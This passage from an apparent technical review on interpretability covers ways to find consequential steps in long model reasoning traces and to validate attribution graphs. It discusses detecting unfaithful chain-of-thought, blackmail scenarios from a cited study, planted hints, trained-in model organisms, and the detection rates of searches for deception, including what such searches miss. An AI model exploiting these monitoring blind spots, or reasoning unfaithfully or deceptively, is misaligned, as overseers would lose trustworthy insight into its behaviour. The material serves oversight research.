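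At a rate of 2 percent, only eight of the 400 sentences in the running example would be consequential, and sampling noise could easily hide them. If the model reaches a given answer half the time, the difference in that answer's frequency between two sets of 100 continuations has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Testing each sentence separately at the usual 5 percent level would flag about 20 sentences by chance, more than twice the number of real ones. Du and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the answer's probability stays constant between a few jumps, which lets them combine the continuations from neighbouring steps.

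They also tested whether a reader could find these steps from the text alone. In one trace, two steps looked almost the same, both raising the possibility that the model had made a mistake. One had no effect, but the other uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from 52 to 94 percent.

Language models asked to rate the steps did poorly, and the best scored about a ninth of what the noise in the labels would allow. Models trained for the task did better on traces that ended in a wrong answer, where 55 to 60 percent of the steps they rated in the top 0.5 percent for importance were consequential. On traces that ended in a correct answer, only 8 to 16 percent were. A person might do better, but an analyst who picks positions by reading the trace will probably miss many that matter.

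### Removing sentences without generating text

An approach that needs less compute leaves the rest of the trace as it is. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete one sentence at a time. After each deletion, they run the model once over the remaining text and record how much less likely each later sentence becomes. A linear model then turns these changes into a score for every pair of sentences. For the running example, this takes about two minutes, the same as CAGE.

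They tested the scores by removing the highest-ranked sentences and measuring how far the probability of a later sentence fell. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method scored 3 to 19 percent higher than the better version of a method from *Thought Anchors* that blocks attention to a sentence instead of deleting it, and 41 to 131 percent higher than the best ranking by a language model that had only read the text.

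The test favours the method, because both measure what happens when sentences are removed from a fixed text. The test does not show what the model would have written if it had never produced the sentence. Planning sentences could therefore score low, since the calculations that follow them are still in the text. The method works best as a first filter, with resampling for the sentences that pass. FlashTrace could do this filtering faster when the target is long, but it follows influence through only a limited number of reasoning steps, as *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) also points out.

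### Finding where the answer becomes fixed

The forced-answer method misses decisions like the one at sentence 13, but it can show when an answer becomes available. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues cut a trace off after each sentence, append a prompt for a final answer, and record the model's confidence in its reply. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence.

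In traces from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position varied more between models than between tasks:

| Model | Share of the trace before the boundary | Tokens in a 10,000-token trace |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 13–23% | 1,300–2,300 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43–68% | 4,300–6,800 |

An analyst who only wants to explain the answer could therefore skip between a third and almost nine tenths of the trace. In the running example, finding the boundary takes 401 forced answers, or about a minute on an H100 if the model processes each shortened text from the beginning. Reusing the attention state from one full pass would reduce this to a few seconds.

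Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text after the boundary matters less by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems. The model kept its answer in 61 percent of runs when they changed 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95 percent when they changed the same share after it.

The two conditions differ in more than position, however. The first also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text from which to recover the right values, while the second left the original calculation intact. With half of the later numbers changed, the answer survived only 72 percent of the time, so the later text has some effect on the answer.

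The researchers also trained a small classifier to detect the boundary from activations, without any forced answers. On problems like those in its training data, it fired too early in 2 to 16 percent of traces, depending on the model, and missed the boundary entirely in up to 25 percent. When it fired at or after the boundary, the median delay was 9 to 30 percent of the trace, which would be 900 to 3,000 tokens in the running example. The classifier can keep a model from generating unnecessary text, but it is too imprecise for choosing a target token.

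The study excluded problems that the model could solve without reasoning, and it did not cover agents, whose work may not lead to a single answer. Resampling can also give very different results from interrupting the model, because a model can be likely to reach an answer long before it could state that answer if interrupted. Du and colleagues found that in 61 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with thinking on, the model was already more likely than not, at the first step, to eventually reach the correct answer.

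### Pruning attention links

Apart from the classifier, the methods so far treat the model as a black box. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) looks for important positions in the attention patterns. It divides the text into blocks of 32 tokens, about a sentence each, and keeps only the strongest links between blocks.

For each block and attention head, the algorithm divides the text into k stretches. It splits each stretch in half, compares a sample block from each half, and keeps the k halves with the highest attention scores. It repeats this until k single blocks remain. A search over k then finds the smallest number of links that preserves the model's next two tokens.

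The algorithm's computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, and its memory use grows in proportion to that length. On reasoning traces of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the algorithm discarded 97 to 99 percent of the links. The remaining pattern used 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the full one.

This could help with long attribution graphs, because the full attention patterns of the running example take up 78 GB. But Rosser and colleagues left MLPs to future work, so their results do not show whether a graph built on the pruned patterns would match one built on the full patterns.

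Two matching tokens are also weak evidence that the important links were kept. The next two tokens are often easy to predict from the last few words, and links that matter for a conclusion 2,000 tokens later may have been discarded. However, in the researchers' own tests, a model that matched two tokens usually produced the rest of the output too.

In another test, Gemma 3 1B, a small model, had to retrieve a fact hidden in a long text. Heavy pruning made the model fail when the fact was near the end of a text longer than 8,000 tokens. Every block keeps the same number of links, but later blocks have more earlier text to link to, so pruning removes a larger share of their links. In a reasoning trace, pruning is therefore heaviest near the final answer.

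The blocks that receive the most attention are not necessarily the most important. In the reasoning traces, the blocks that set up the problem and stated the final answer received the most. Rosser and colleagues attribute this to attention's general tendency to favour the start of a text and the most recent tokens. Bogdan and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.22 between the attention a sentence received from selected heads and its effect on later sentences, measured by resampling.

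### Circuits at selected reasoning tokens

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) present CIE-Scorer in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. The system tries to detect reasoning traces that do not reflect how the model reached its answer. It builds a small attribution graph for each sentence, using only a few of the sentence's tokens.

CIE-Scorer chooses the tokens in three steps:

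1. It drops tokens with low entropy, which are those the model was almost certain to write.
2. It replaces each remaining token with an alternative, has the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions change. The average of the two changes, weighted by λ, is the necessity score N.
3. It ranks the tokens by N × (1 + βH), where H is the entropy and β sets how much it counts, and keeps the top few that are not redundant. (Both N and H are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.)

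The last selected token is the target of the graph, and only features at the selected tokens can be sources. A neural network then condenses each graph into a list of numbers. CIE-Scorer compares the sequence of lists with the model's ordinary activations for the same sentences and treats a large mismatch as evidence that the written reasoning is unfaithful.

Shen and colleagues compared this with CRV, the method of *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), which builds a graph for every reasoning step without selecting tokens. Selection reduced traced tokens by 62 to 69 percent and peak memory by 48 to 55 percent. The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, so the smaller graphs should have between a tenth and a seventh as many possible edges. On an 80 GB GPU, CRV ran out of memory on two of the four datasets.

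| Dataset | CIE-Scorer accuracy | CRV accuracy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA | 69.0% | out of memory | 57.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 78.0% | 68.0% | 67.8% |
| AQuA | 77.0% | 63.0% | 73.7% |
| HLE-Bio | 78.0% | out of memory | 70.2% |

Both parts of the selection rule contributed to average accuracy, which fell by 10 points when the researchers selected tokens by entropy alone and by 6.5 points when they used the replacement test alone.

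The comparison with CRV does not isolate the effect of selection, because CIE-Scorer also processes its graphs differently. People assigned the correct labels by judging the traces against written criteria, so high accuracy shows that the system's outputs match those judgements, which may differ from what happened inside the model.

For long traces, the main limitation is that each graph covers one sentence. Features in earlier sentences cannot be sources, so the graph cannot show that a conclusion depended on a number from 4,000 tokens earlier. CIE-Scorer connects sentences by their order and similarity, but neither is evidence that one sentence influenced another. Limiting each graph to one sentence keeps it small, but an analyst who wants to know where a result came from needs sources from the whole trace.

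### A coarse-to-fine budget

In the running example, the analyst can combine these methods by running a low-compute test on every sentence, then a more compute-intensive test on the best candidates, and finally building graphs for only five target tokens.

| Step | Work | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each of the 400 sentences in turn | 400 forward passes | 2 minutes |
| Resample around the 40 highest-ranked sentences | 8,000 continuations, 40 million tokens | at least 20 minutes |
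| Encode the 20 most important sentences | 500 tokens, 1.8 million active features | under 1 second |
| Build graphs for five targets, 7,500 features each | 37,500 backward passes | 25 minutes to 3.2 hours |

The second step keeps 40 candidate sentences because deleting a sentence can understate its importance, for instance when the model repeats the same result elsewhere. For each candidate, the analyst generates 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after. An analyst who cares more about the answer than the reasoning that led to it can also search for the commitment boundary, which takes another minute.

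The analyst also has to choose a target token within each sentence. Of the five targets, one could be the final answer, another the value at the commitment boundary, and the other three could come from the sentences with the largest effects in resampling. In a planning sentence, the best target is probably the word where the plan departs from the alternatives, such as "decimal" in a decision to convert to decimal. The replacement test from CIE-Scorer could help find that word.

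Selecting positions also reduces the memory the graphs need. Allowing only the features at the 500 selected tokens as sources cuts the 7,500 rows of each graph from 540 GB to 27 GB. For another 4 GB, the analyst can add one node per layer at each unselected position to represent that layer's whole MLP output. These nodes have no interpretation, but they show how much influence came from the unselected text, and a large share means that the analyst picked the wrong sentences.

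By these estimates, the whole procedure takes between 47 minutes and 3.5 hours of GPU time, but real software will probably be slower. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one graph for a simple question about an image, with the same limit of 7,500 features, took 20 minutes on an H100. If that input had 300 tokens, the upper-limit calculation for the running example's model would give only about a minute.

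Reading five graphs takes an analyst about ten hours. If each graph has an independent one-in-four chance of giving a satisfying explanation, the chance of getting at least one is 76 percent. Automatic annotation would cost about $3 and leave the analyst more time to test the explanations.

### How the selection rule shapes the findings

Different rules pick out different kinds of sentence:

| Selection rule | Sentences ranked highest |
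|---|---|
| Forced answers (Bogdan and colleagues) | Calculations |
| Resampling (Bogdan and colleagues) | Plans, doubts and backtracking |
| Attention after pruning (Rosser and colleagues) | Problem set-up and final answer |

The first two rows come from the same 20 traces, so they differ only because of the selection method. An analyst might conclude that the model reasons by calculating if they built graphs only for positions from the first row, or by planning if they used only those from the second.

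Resampling can find only points where the model might have done something else. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that always evaluates a logical expression correctly. Each step may be necessary, but none changes the chance of a correct answer, so none counts as important. Resampling would therefore select no positions for an analyst who wanted to know how the model evaluates expressions.

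The same problem affects the search for unfaithful reasoning. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a hint at the answer. At least one consequential step appeared in 58 percent of responses without the hint but only 15 percent with it, because the hint had usually determined the answer before the reasoning began. A lack of consequential steps can be a warning sign, but the analyst then has to look for the cause in the prompt.

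Selecting positions by high entropy introduces a different bias, because it excludes highly predictable tokens. The line break where Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme was highly predictable, so an entropy filter would probably have discarded the only token that showed the plan.

Any rule based on the final answer will also miss events that do not affect that answer. A model may notice that it is being tested, or consider deceiving the user and decide against it, without changing its answer. To find such events, the analyst should encode every token and search for the relevant features, provided the dictionary has them.

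When analysing every sentence would take too much work, the analyst can use part of the analysis on sentences drawn at random. These are unlikely to include a rare event, but they show what the main selection rule tends to leave out. If a person examines 50 of the 400 sentences at random and finds no sign of deception, up to about 22 of the 400 could still contain it, at 95 percent confidence.

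## Checking that a cheaper analysis gives the same answer

An analysis that averages over sentences or skips positions can go wrong in two ways. It may differ from the full per-token analysis, or it may agree with the full analysis when that is itself wrong about the model. If both analyses predict the effect of an intervention, such as switching off a feature, the total error splits into two parts:

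a − y = (a − f) + (f − y)

Here a is the cheaper analysis's prediction, f is the full analysis's prediction, and y is the effect measured in the model. Suppose switching off some features lowers the probability of an answer by 30 percentage points, while the full graph predicts 24 and a sentence-level graph predicts 10. The sentence-level graph is off by 20 points, of which 14 come from averaging and 6 from the full method's own error.

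| Check | What it measures | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Full analysis of a short excerpt | a − f | Whether the full analysis is right |
| Interventions on the model | a − y | Causes that the analysis never listed |
| Traces with a planted cause | How often the analysis finds a known cause | Whether natural causes are as easy to find |

### Comparing with the full analysis on an excerpt

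In the running example, an analyst can compute the full graph for an excerpt of 100 tokens, or about four sentences. The excerpt has 358,400 active features, so tracing them all takes at most 18 minutes on one H100, and the edges take up about 64 GB.

The model should still process the whole trace up to the end of the excerpt, so that the activations are the same as in the full run, but the analyst traces only within the excerpt. The edges there are exactly the same as in the full graph, because information moving between two tokens can pass only through the positions between them. If the two analyses use different dictionaries, their features will not correspond, but the analyst can still compare how strongly each sentence influences each later one.

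A reasonable pass mark is the agreement between two full graphs whose dictionaries differ only in random starting point. That agreement can be low. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) rewrote the features of one SAE as combinations of another's. The second SAE's graph then reproduced 85 percent of the first graph's squared size, but only 47 percent when limited to the second SAE's active features, as attribution graphs normally are.

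When the goal is to find events, the lower-compute analysis must reach a set detection rate to pass, meaning the share of the full analysis's events that it also flags. If it flags all n events that the full analysis found, the analyst can be 95 percent confident that its detection rate is at least 0.05^(1/n). This lower bound is 90 percent for 29 events, 95 percent for 59 and 99 percent for 299. One excerpt will rarely contain that many events, so the test needs excerpts from many traces.

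A short excerpt cannot test links that span thousands of tokens. The analyst can repeat the comparison at 25, 50 and 100 tokens, in both early and late parts of the trace, to see whether agreement falls with length. If it does, agreement is probably worse at 10,000 tokens. Der and colleagues' turn-level graphs matched interventions less well at six turns than at two.

### Errors in the full method

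Many SAEs keep only the largest feature values, which can make an attribution graph inaccurate. Switching off a feature at one layer can push features at the next layer across the SAE's cutoff, but the graph assumes that the same features stay active. In five pairs of SAEs for small Pythia language models, Li found that switching off one feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. In one pair, the graph's median error was 74 percent of the true change in feature values. Selecting the features again after the predicted change reduced the error to 12 percent. For a pair of SAEs that keep every positive value, the ordinary graph's error was below 8 percent.

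The correction improved predictions of the features but not of the output. In a test of whether the model chose the right verb form, the corrected feature values gave an average error of 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. An analyst who wants to know what an intervention does should therefore run the model again. On a GPU, this also took less time than the corrected graph for every number of interventions that Li timed.

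Errors also grow from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and its replacement, then compared how the activations responded. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over further layers, the directions of the responses drifted apart gradually, but their sizes could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. They fixed the attention patterns in both models, so these figures exclude any error from attention.

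Hu and colleagues found no hidden build-up of errors in their transcoders for a reasoning model. Replacing some of the layers always changed the model's predictions less than replacing all of them. But they did not test how changing a feature affects the model, and their transcoders cover only the difference between two models. Until there is more evidence, a path that crosses many layers needs more checking than a short one.

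### Can cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

A CLT can produce the right output through the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small network with a known mechanism. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one input is true. Its first layer prepares the two XORs and its second layer combines them. The CLT reproduced both layers perfectly with no active second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, so its graph showed one step instead of the network's two.

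Training encourages this shortcut because the sparsity penalty applies to each active feature but rises little when an already active feature writes to more layers. The usual penalty depends on the norm of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. For N vectors of equal norm, this grows with √N, while N separate features would incur about N times the penalty of one.

Gemma-2-2B shows signs of the same problem. A CLT attributed nearly all the direct influence on the output to the first two layers, while per-layer transcoders spread it evenly across layers. When the model recited a software licence, the CLT's graph suggested pure memorisation, but the per-layer graph showed a general mechanism for lists of verbs plus a memorised correction.

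One reply is that a lookup table is easy to learn for the small network, which has only 16 possible inputs, but would need far too many entries for a language model. Another is that nobody knows Gemma's true mechanism, so the per-layer graph may be the wrong one. Some critics also argue that a shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. That standard is fair for predicting behaviour, but it does not help an analyst who wants to know whether a model did the calculation it wrote down.

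Per-layer transcoders can also learn the wrong mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder on a network that computes absolute values, with one input repeated in 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder learned a separate feature for that input, although the network processes it like any other. The feature disappeared when the transcoder was trained to match the network's response to small changes in input. For real models, a practical precaution is to build both kinds of graph for the excerpt and treat any step that appears in only one as unconfirmed.

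### Interventions on the model

To test a claim such as "these features in sentence 13 led to that result", the analyst suppresses the features and measures how the result changes. The analyst then does the same with 19 control groups of equally active features at the same positions. The claim passes if the effect has the predicted sign and is larger than that of every control group, which would happen by chance at most 5 percent of the time.

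The claim should include at least one intermediate step. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, an intervention with frozen attention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because it repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Letting attention change makes the test harder to pass, because the graph leaves out the effects of those changes.

The test should also use prompts that were not used to build the explanation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines a common score for circuits, which measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's output when researchers replace everything outside it. The score was sometimes higher for the circuit that did worse on held-out behaviour. A circuit can score well because it fits the replacement signals, even if the model normally produces its output differently.

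An intervention that has no effect is weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter. According to *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), switching off a single CLT feature usually has no effect, because other features can substitute for it. On average, only 185 features had any effect in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B. Suppressing a whole supernode is therefore a fairer test than switching off one feature.

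### The cost of interventions on long outputs

Testing an intervention on a one-word answer takes one forward pass. In a long output, a change at token 500 can alter everything the model writes afterwards, so there is no single result to compare. The analyst can either hold the later text fixed or have the model regenerate it many times.

| | Fixed text | Resampled text |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the text as written depend on this feature? | Would the outcome have been different without it? |
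| Work for a change at token 500 | One forward pass | 200 continuations, 1.9 million tokens |
| Time on one H100 | 0.3 seconds | At least a minute |

The resampling figures assume 100 continuations with the intervention and 100 without. Adding the 19 control groups brings the total to 20 million tokens, which takes at least ten minutes. Smaller effects require more continuations. If the model gives an answer half the time, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point change in that rate requires about 1,600 continuations per condition. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used 45,000 generations to test two kinds of planted hint on 50 questions and three models.

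The two approaches often give different results. Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to one sentence at a time on fixed text, and compared the effects on later sentences with the effects measured by resampling. The rank correlation averaged 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some of the gap is sampling noise, but using fixed text can also understate the effect of planning sentences, as deleting them does.

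*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a compromise that takes less compute. The method is to make small random changes to the numbers in one reasoning step and have the model answer immediately, with the earlier steps either intact or also changed. This shows whether the model is using the step at that point, but not what it would have gone on to write.

The wording of an edit matters too. *Thought Branches* reports an experiment on scenarios in which models blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage this had effects near zero, while sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced itself at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. An analyst who tests only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that the reasoning has no influence.

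### Traces with a planted cause

An analyst can test the lower-compute analysis by planting a known cause for it to find. The analyst adds a hint to some prompts, leaves others clean, and runs the analysis without knowing which prompts contain the hint. To pass, the analysis has to find the hint in all 59 planted traces, which would be evidence of a detection rate of at least 95 percent. It also has to raise few enough false alarms for a person to check each one. Once the traces exist, encoding all 59 takes about half a minute on an H100.

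The planted causes should vary in strength and position, because real ones may be subtle. In another experiment from *Thought Branches*, a prompt mentioned that a professor favoured a wrong answer. The researchers took 40 traces that reached this answer without mentioning the hint, copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, usually without a sharp jump at any one sentence. A method that selects sentences with large individual effects could miss this kind of influence.

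Researchers can also train a behaviour into a model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that such a model should show the behaviour reliably when triggered and keep the original model's abilities. Even then, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that the training method strongly affects how easily interpretability tools detect the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. The analyst should therefore test several models, trained in different ways, and report the worst result.

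The most controlled test, in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), uses a network whose true features are known. Transcoders reproduced the output of the network's MLP with an error of 0.01, but their features had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. SAEs had an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465. Low reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee that a dictionary has found the right features.

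### Reasoning features that respond to surface words

The same approach can test a single feature by inserting the words it may respond to into text that lacks the concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* applies this test to 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, the researchers selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning traces and ordinary web text, then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into the ordinary text.

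Between 45 and 90 percent of the features became more active, depending on the combination, counting even small increases. In the 14 main combinations, 23 to 66 percent showed a large increase. An SAE trained partly on reasoning traces did no better than the rest, with 59 and 77 percent responding on the two datasets.

In a test of 248 of the remaining features, the language model Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature detected and wrote counterexamples over up to ten rounds. Some counterexamples were texts without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half its maximum. Others were paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but reduced the activation to below 5 percent of the maximum. None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

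This is strong evidence that greater activity on reasoning traces doesn't justify giving a feature a label such as "reasoning". It is weaker evidence that SAEs contain no information about reasoning. The search for counterexamples could reject a feature that tracks reasoning imperfectly, and the researchers say that reasoning may be spread over many features. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, so a feature that depends on a longer argument had little chance to activate.

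The full test took about three hours on one GPU for each combination. It is practical for an analyst who depends on a few labels, and should be run before using those labels to search a long trace.

### The standard for each kind of finding

| Finding | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Something happened here | One hit, confirmed with per-token features and a tested label |
| The trace is about this | Agreement with the full analysis on excerpts from several parts of the trace |
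| This caused the output | A successful intervention on each step, with resampling if the claim is about the outcome |
| This did not happen | A measured detection rate and a statement of what the analysis covered |

Sentence averages and selected positions are good enough for a first search. They may miss most events, but they can still find one, and the analyst can check each hit at full detail. They can also be used for a summary, because missing one brief event rarely changes the description. Interventions add little to a summary, since a trace can be about geometry even if no single geometry feature affects the answer.

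Explanations are harder to check because the excerpt comparison cannot cover a cause thousands of tokens earlier. The evidence for a long-range explanation therefore comes almost entirely from interventions.

### What a negative finding has to state

A search that finds nothing is only as informative as its chance of finding something. If π is the chance that a trace contains deception before the search, and r is the chance that the search would detect it, the chance after an empty search is

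π(1 − r) / (1 − πr)

Suppose the prior probability of deception, π, is 10 percent. Suppose also that the probability is 0.8 that the dictionary has a suitable feature, 0.8 that the feature has the right label, and 0.5 that averaging preserves the event. Multiplying these three gives a detection rate of 0.32, so a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of deception only from 10 to 7 percent. With a detection rate of 0.95, the same result would lower it to about 0.6 percent.

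A reader can judge a negative finding only if it states:

- which tokens and layers the analyst examined, and whether this included the prompt and any hidden instructions;
- which features counted as evidence, and how the analyst tested their labels;
- how much of the activations the dictionary failed to reconstruct, since the event could be in that part;
- how brief or weak an event could be before the search would miss it;
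- how many planted cases the search found, and how they differ from the behaviour in question;
- for a failed intervention, the smallest effect that the number of continuations could have revealed.

In the running example, a defensible claim might read, "We encoded all 10,000 tokens at 28 layers and found no activity above our threshold in the 12 deception features we tested. The same search found all 59 planted cases, each lasting at least five tokens, so it probably detects at least 95 percent of cases like these. It may miss shorter cases, other kinds of deception, and anything in the 16 percent of the activations that the dictionary did not reconstruct."
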